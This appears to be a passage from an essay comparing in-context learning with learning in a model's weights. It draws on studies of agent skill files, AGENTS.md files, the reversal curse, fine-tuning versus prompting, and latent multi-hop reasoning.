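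The 87 professional tasks covered eight fields, and each had a program to check the result. People wrote the skills to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the solution to a particular task. The agent had to notice for itself that a skill was available and relevant. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

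The average gain from skills is probably higher than users should expect, because the reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills that were much better than typical ones.

Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think that training data cover the procedures of specialist fields less well, so a document has more to add there. In that case, skills would be teaching the model new procedures. But a rarely used procedure is also more likely to lie dormant, so unlocking would produce the same pattern.

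One task shows how hard it is to tell teaching from unlocking. Agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and gave the exact functions to call. Success rose to 68.5%. The method is in public manuals, and most of these models could probably have described it if asked, but they did not choose it without the skill. A third condition, with a one-line hint naming only the method, would show how much of the improvement came from unlocking.

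Other skills supplied details that an agent could hardly have guessed, such as a quirk in a data source or the exact file format the checking program expected. Supplying these details counts as teaching, though of a modest kind.

### Can a model write its own instructions?

If instruction files only unlock skills a model already has, the model might be able to write the files itself. Li and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to study a task and write instruction files for it without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with those files.

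| | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with the self-written skills than with no skills at all. Li and colleagues inspected a sample of runs and found problems other than missing knowledge, so the result doesn't establish that the human-written skills contain knowledge the models lack. In ten of the twelve runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skill file. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time for the task. Some files did contain confident mistakes. One stated that a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, and the second agent accepted this and got the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers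 later changed the checking program to allow the millimetre reading as well, so even this example isn't clear-cut. One of the best results came from a file that listed the exact items the checking program would look for.

How much self-written skills lower performance also varies between studies. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, cites an earlier edition of the benchmark in which they lowered performance by only 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 42.9% with self-written skills, 45.5% without any skill and 56.4% with human-written ones. Skills that a program had repeatedly optimised reached 60.7%. So machine-written skills can help, at least after much refinement. Refinement presumably involves trying a skill out, and trials can supply information that the model did not have at the start.

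Even a perfectly clean experiment of this kind would not settle whether documents teach new skills or unlock dormant ones. An agent that doesn't think of Log-Pearson while assessing floods is unlikely to think of it while writing advice about floods. People, too, often can't recall a name that they would recognise at once. We would therefore expect an agent to fail to write down a skill if that skill were dormant.

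### Files that agents follow without benefit

Programmers also write files, often called AGENTS.md, that introduce a coding agent to a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with and without these files. On 300 tasks from well-known projects, the success rate was 0.5 percentage points lower with files the agents had generated than with no file. On 138 tasks from more obscure projects, it was 2 points lower with generated files and 2.4 points higher with files written by the projects' developers. None of these three differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose by about 20% with the files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, lists a second 2026 study, by Khatri, among the null or conflicting results.

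The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but agents with an overview were no quicker to find the parts that needed changing.

The likely explanation is that the files repeat what an agent can find by looking through the project or what the model already knows about common Python tools, so they neither teach new skills nor unlock dormant ones. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) gives an example from SkillsBench's collection, where the trip-planning skills mainly explained how to run scripts that a capable agent could understand by reading them.

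This result shows that a document can change a model's behavior without making the model more capable. The label experiments didn't separate these two effects. Here, the mention of uv gave the agent new information, since it couldn't have known the developers' preference. The agent reliably followed that preference but didn't need the information to fix the bug.

### Mindware

Unlocking a dormant skill sounds like System 1, because a cue triggers a stored response. If documents and demonstrations do nothing more than that, comparing in-context learning with deliberate thought seems mistaken.

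The inference fails because human deliberation also depends on stored procedures. Keith Stanovich uses psychologist David Perkins's term "mindware" for the rules, strategies and knowledge that a person can retrieve from memory to solve a problem. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people say 95%. Someone who has never learned to reason about base rates has what Stanovich calls a mindware gap, and is unlikely to find the right answer by concentrating harder.

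To reach the answer deliberately, a person has to notice that 95% is suspect, retrieve a better method and keep the problem in mind while applying it. Retrieving the method unlocks a dormant capability, but the whole process is still a textbook case of Type 2 thinking. With enough practice the same method can become automatic, so we can't tell from where a procedure was stored whether the person is using it deliberately or automatically.

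The reply removes an objection to calling ICL System 2 but gives no positive reason to do so. It shifts attention to the other two steps. In a prompt with demonstrations, the model doesn't need to notice that its usual response is wrong, because the person who chose the examples has already done so. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make this point when they say that the user does the generalising. An agent in SkillsBench comes a little closer to doing this step itself, since it has to recognise from a brief description that a skill applies. But these agents write out their reasoning as they work, so their successes show little about what a model can do in a single pass.

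It would also help to know whether agents can tell when to disregard a document. Li and colleagues found 13 tasks on which skills lowered the success rate, and suggest that on some of these the agent followed a recipe from the skill instead of a better approach it would otherwise have taken. If so, the agent overrode its default approach without judging whether the recipe was better. But the drops are too small to be strong evidence. The largest was 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of 54 per condition.

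The objection also fails in the other direction, because a process that acquires something new needn't be deliberate. A dog that comes to expect food at the sound of a bell has learned something, and nobody supposes that it reasoned. Whether the prompt taught a skill or unlocked it is thus a separate question from how the model uses it:

| | Use that resembles association | Use that resembles following a rule |
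|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Answering "purple" after "plum" | Working through a known statistical method that a skill has named |
| Taught | Translating Kalamang words met in example sentences | Applying the stated grammar of a constructed language |

Gemini's performance on Kalamang belongs mostly in the lower left. It took in hundreds of unfamiliar words but made little use of the rules printed beside them. The person in Tanzer's study scored higher with the original materials and may well have relied on the explanations, but a result from one learner with one set of books can't show which part of the books helped.

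## Does the same document work differently in training and in the prompt?

Gemini had the Kalamang grammar in its prompt, but a developer could have trained it on the book instead. If ICL is the flexible system and IWL the habitual one, a model should be able to reverse a fact in its prompt or combine it with another. If it was trained on the fact instead, it should mostly be limited to repeating it when similar wording comes up. Russin's small networks showed this contrast. They could place new animals from the prompt but not from their weights.

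The simplest test uses a fact of the form "A is B" and the question "Who is B?":

```
Fact:      Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies".
Question:  Who composed "Abyssal Melodies"?
```

A model such as GPT-4 can easily answer the question when the fact is in the prompt, but usually can't when the fact appeared only in its training data, and only in this order.

### The reversal curse

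In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented Hawthorne and other celebrities so that no model could already know about them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on facts about them. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The name always came first for some facts, and the description always came first for others.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
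|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When a description came first in the question, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried larger data sets, other models, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped.

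What training adjusts helps explain the failure. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises *p*(B | A), the probability of the description after the name, but the question depends on *p*(A | B), which no training step targets. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall anything, because attention heads can find the earlier mention of "Abyssal Melodies" and retrieve the name that appeared with it.

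GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

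Human habits can also work in only one direction. Most adults can recite the alphabet without thinking, but saying it backwards takes effort. The comparison of IWL with habit therefore fits the evidence so far fairly well.

### One set of invented facts, two ways of learning

The reversal curse concerns one kind of inference, but Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and in-context learning more broadly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. For the largest data sets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents, which repeated one another a good deal. They counted the model's choice as whichever of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability. The model wrote no reasoning in either condition, so the study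 compares direct answering after fine-tuning with direct answering from the prompt.

Besides Berglund's celebrities, they used three sets of facts built from nonsense words:

- A hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- Sixty-nine pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Here the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements.
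- A large body of knowledge about 110 categories. It copied the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects, but dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles.

Without the material, Gemini performed at about chance on the first two sets and on the celebrities. These were the results with it:

| Test | Fine-tuning | Material in the prompt |
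|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Worse than the prompt | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Categories: reversals and syllogisms | Reversals above chance | Clearly better |
| Categories: everything that follows from one fact | Poor | Hardly any better |

The near-zero score on celebrities is below chance, since the model had four names to choose from. After fine-tuning, it always chose wrong names that it had been trained to produce, whatever the description, much as a habit can be triggered in the wrong situation.

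### Where training did as well

On some tests, including syllogisms about the categories, fine-tuning a smaller version of Gemini worked better than putting the same information in its prompt. Small models are poor at using long prompts, so the advantage of ICL depends on how capable the model is.

Fine-tuning also partly overcame the reversal curse when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" has probably also trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it another route from eagles to birds. Lampinen and colleagues note that this route may be associative rather than logical. Even so, an isolated fact about an imaginary composer has no such route, so it is close to the worst case for IWL.

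When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with unfamiliar nonsense words, accuracy from the prompt dropped significantly.

They also tried teaching the model a procedure instead of facts. It had to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules that turned 64<sup>x</sup> into x<sup>64</sup> and "sin" into "meep", and then handle combinations it had not seen. ICL did better with few examples but gained little from more, while fine-tuning improved steadily as the number of examples grew.

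### Training on one's own conclusions

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, a developer can have it draw the inference before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write out what followed from the training material and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Some conclusions came from single sentences, as when "trillips are taller than zax" yields "zax are shorter than trillips". For others, the model had the whole training set in its prompt and looked for connections between documents.

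Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as ICL on the celebrities and better on many of the other tests. It even helped with reworded versions of facts from the original data. Yet the additions contained no new information, because everything in them followed from the original data. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning by thinking, in which further computation makes information easier to use. A student does something similar when she works through the consequences of her notes before a closed-book exam.

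Another remedy is to change the training task by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in, so that it sometimes has to supply A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two versions of this method on three sets of invented facts. Accuracy on reversed questions ranged from 17% to 100%, compared with close to zero after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to zero when they never hid A.

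Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the models stored "A is B" and "B is A" as one piece of knowledge. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step from one fact's state led to its reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that the models probably stored a separate entry for each direction, though their method would miss a more complicated link. If they are right, the remedy adds a second one-way association without making the first any more flexible.

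### City 50337

Research on out-of-context reasoning complicates the impression so far that training stores associations that work only in the form the model practised. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, the AI researcher Owain Evans (2026) uses the term for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in its context window. The reasoning may happen within a forward pass or during training.

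The best-known example of reasoning during training comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with names like "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city. For instance, City 50337 was 2,300 km from Istanbul and 9,000 km from Seoul. Three such distances are normally enough to identify a point on a globe, and the distances given for City 50337 identify it as Paris, but no document named Paris or said anything else about the city.

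Treutlein and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 what City 50337 was, which country it was in, and what people commonly ate there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model wrote no reasoning. It was far from reliable, but it gave the right answers (Paris, France, baguettes) more often than chance on all three kinds of question.

In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 16 giving 5 and 3 giving 1. When asked to define the function in code, it gave a correct definition (here, divide by three and round down) with an average probability of 0.43, against 0.03 for the baseline. When given an output, it named a possible input with a probability of 0.60, against 0.11 for the baseline.

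Placing the same documents in the prompt worked worse than training in every task, and in the city task it essentially failed. This appears to be the reverse of what the dual-process account predicts, but Treutlein and colleagues had chosen the tasks to suit fine-tuning. They used up to 200 documents in the prompt, compared with as many as 32,000 relevant ones in training, and did not let the model reason in writing about the documents in the prompt. In-context learning also improved in preliminary runs with GPT-4. The result shows that the prompt isn't always the better place for a document, but it is only weak evidence about which is better in general.

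### Did the model work out that it was Paris?

A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' online post about the paper offered a simpler explanation. In this account, GPT-3.5 already had a representation of Paris before fine-tuning, which it could use to compute distances, name the country and talk about bread. "City 50337" had no particular associations. Each training step slightly strengthened whichever connections improved the predicted distance, until the name activated the representation of Paris. The model could then do the rest with abilities it already had. The commenter doubted that this deserves to be called reasoning.

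Treutlein and colleagues also think that the model probably learns an internal representation for each new name. On a task they designed without any names, the model did poorly but still better than the baseline. One reply in the discussion points out that models predict more examples like those in training much more reliably than they answer questions about what underlies them, so a link to the right concept doesn't form automatically. Another reports only a weak correlation (about 0.16) between how well a model predicted a function's outputs for unfamiliar inputs and how well it could define the function.

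The deflationary account seems broadly right about Paris, and it also explains how a model with the reversal curse can invert a function. Once the function's name evokes division by three, the model can multiply by three, which it learned to do long before, so it doesn't have to run its training examples backwards. In the terms used for documents in a prompt, training taught the model one link and unlocked the rest. No step in this process resembles a person working with a map and a pair of compasses, but changing the weights still produced something much more flexible than a habit.

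### Combining two facts without writing

Evans's other main example takes place in a forward pass. Suppose a model must immediately say who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. It has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela, and it is unlikely to have memorised the answer to such an odd question. The spider example from Claude's J-space, in which the concept of a spider links webs to eight legs, is evidence that models can take such steps.

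Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, wanted to exclude memorisation altogether, so they used invented people. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then have to say where Russ's spouse was born. The fine-tuning data included many solved questions of this form about other people. These were the results for direct answers:

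| Where the model met the two facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In separate training documents | Chance |
| In the same training document | Above chance |
| Together in the prompt | Above chance |
| One in fine-tuning, the other in its original training | About 20% |

Four models, including GPT-4o, answered at chance even though they had learned the separate facts. They answered well when they could write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay", whereas training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" in its input. Within a single pass, the internal state that leads the model to produce the name may not cue the next fact. Writing the name down puts it in the input, where the model has learned to respond to it.

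The last row of the table comes from questions such as "Who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language?" Nadia is an invented person who likes Scala. Llama 3 answered only about 65% of the ordinary questions about things like Scala, so 20% is a respectable score. Because no document could have contained the answer, the model must have combined the facts itself.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The networks correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that combined two. When the training text also included combined facts about some of the people, accuracy on combined questions about those people rose as high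 as 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine formats the researchers tried. They infer that the networks had learned more associations about particular people but no general way to combine facts.

The case of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen shows that this explanation is incomplete for larger models, since she never appeared in a combined fact either. The difference may lie in the middle term. Scala and Paris appear in many contexts in ordinary training text, whereas Hay and the friends in Karmim's biographies appear in only a handful of facts. When a new name is linked to a concept that appears in many contexts, the model seems able to use what it has learned about that concept.

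Longer chains are harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to combine two, three or four facts in one pass. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Current models do better than these experiments suggest. In informal tests in 2026, GPT-6 Astra often answered newly written questions that required about four or five facts in sequence without writing any reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. These tests used only 24 questions, but anyone who equates the weights with habit still has to explain the results.

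### Deliberation or an open book?

Models can usually do more with a new fact when it is in the prompt than when they have learned it in training, where what they learn is often tied to the cue they practised with. This difference gives some support to Russin's comparison, but easier access to the fact can explain most of it. A person with a reference book open can look up who composed "Abyssal Melodies" as easily as what Hawthorne composed, and looking it up takes hardly any thought.

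Balesni's models are good evidence for this reading. After training, they had both facts about Russ and Hay in their weights, and they could combine them once they had written "Hay". Until then, the knowledge was there but not in a form that the next step could use. Lampinen's enlarged training data also support this reading, because the weights became more flexible when the conclusions were easier to reach.

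A prompt keeps premises available much as working memory does, and this access is part of deliberation, but reasoning also requires using the premises. The contrast between training and prompting fits Smith and DeCoster's slow-learning and quick-learning memories better than it fits Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because deliberate thought can draw on both memories.

Having the documents in the prompt helped least in Lampinen's hardest test, where the material said only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to derive everything else from what other documents said about the larger one. If the prompt engaged a deliberate system, it should have helped most there, because that test required the most inference. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model and the nonsense words may have hindered it, so the test is worth repeating on a current model, with and without written steps.
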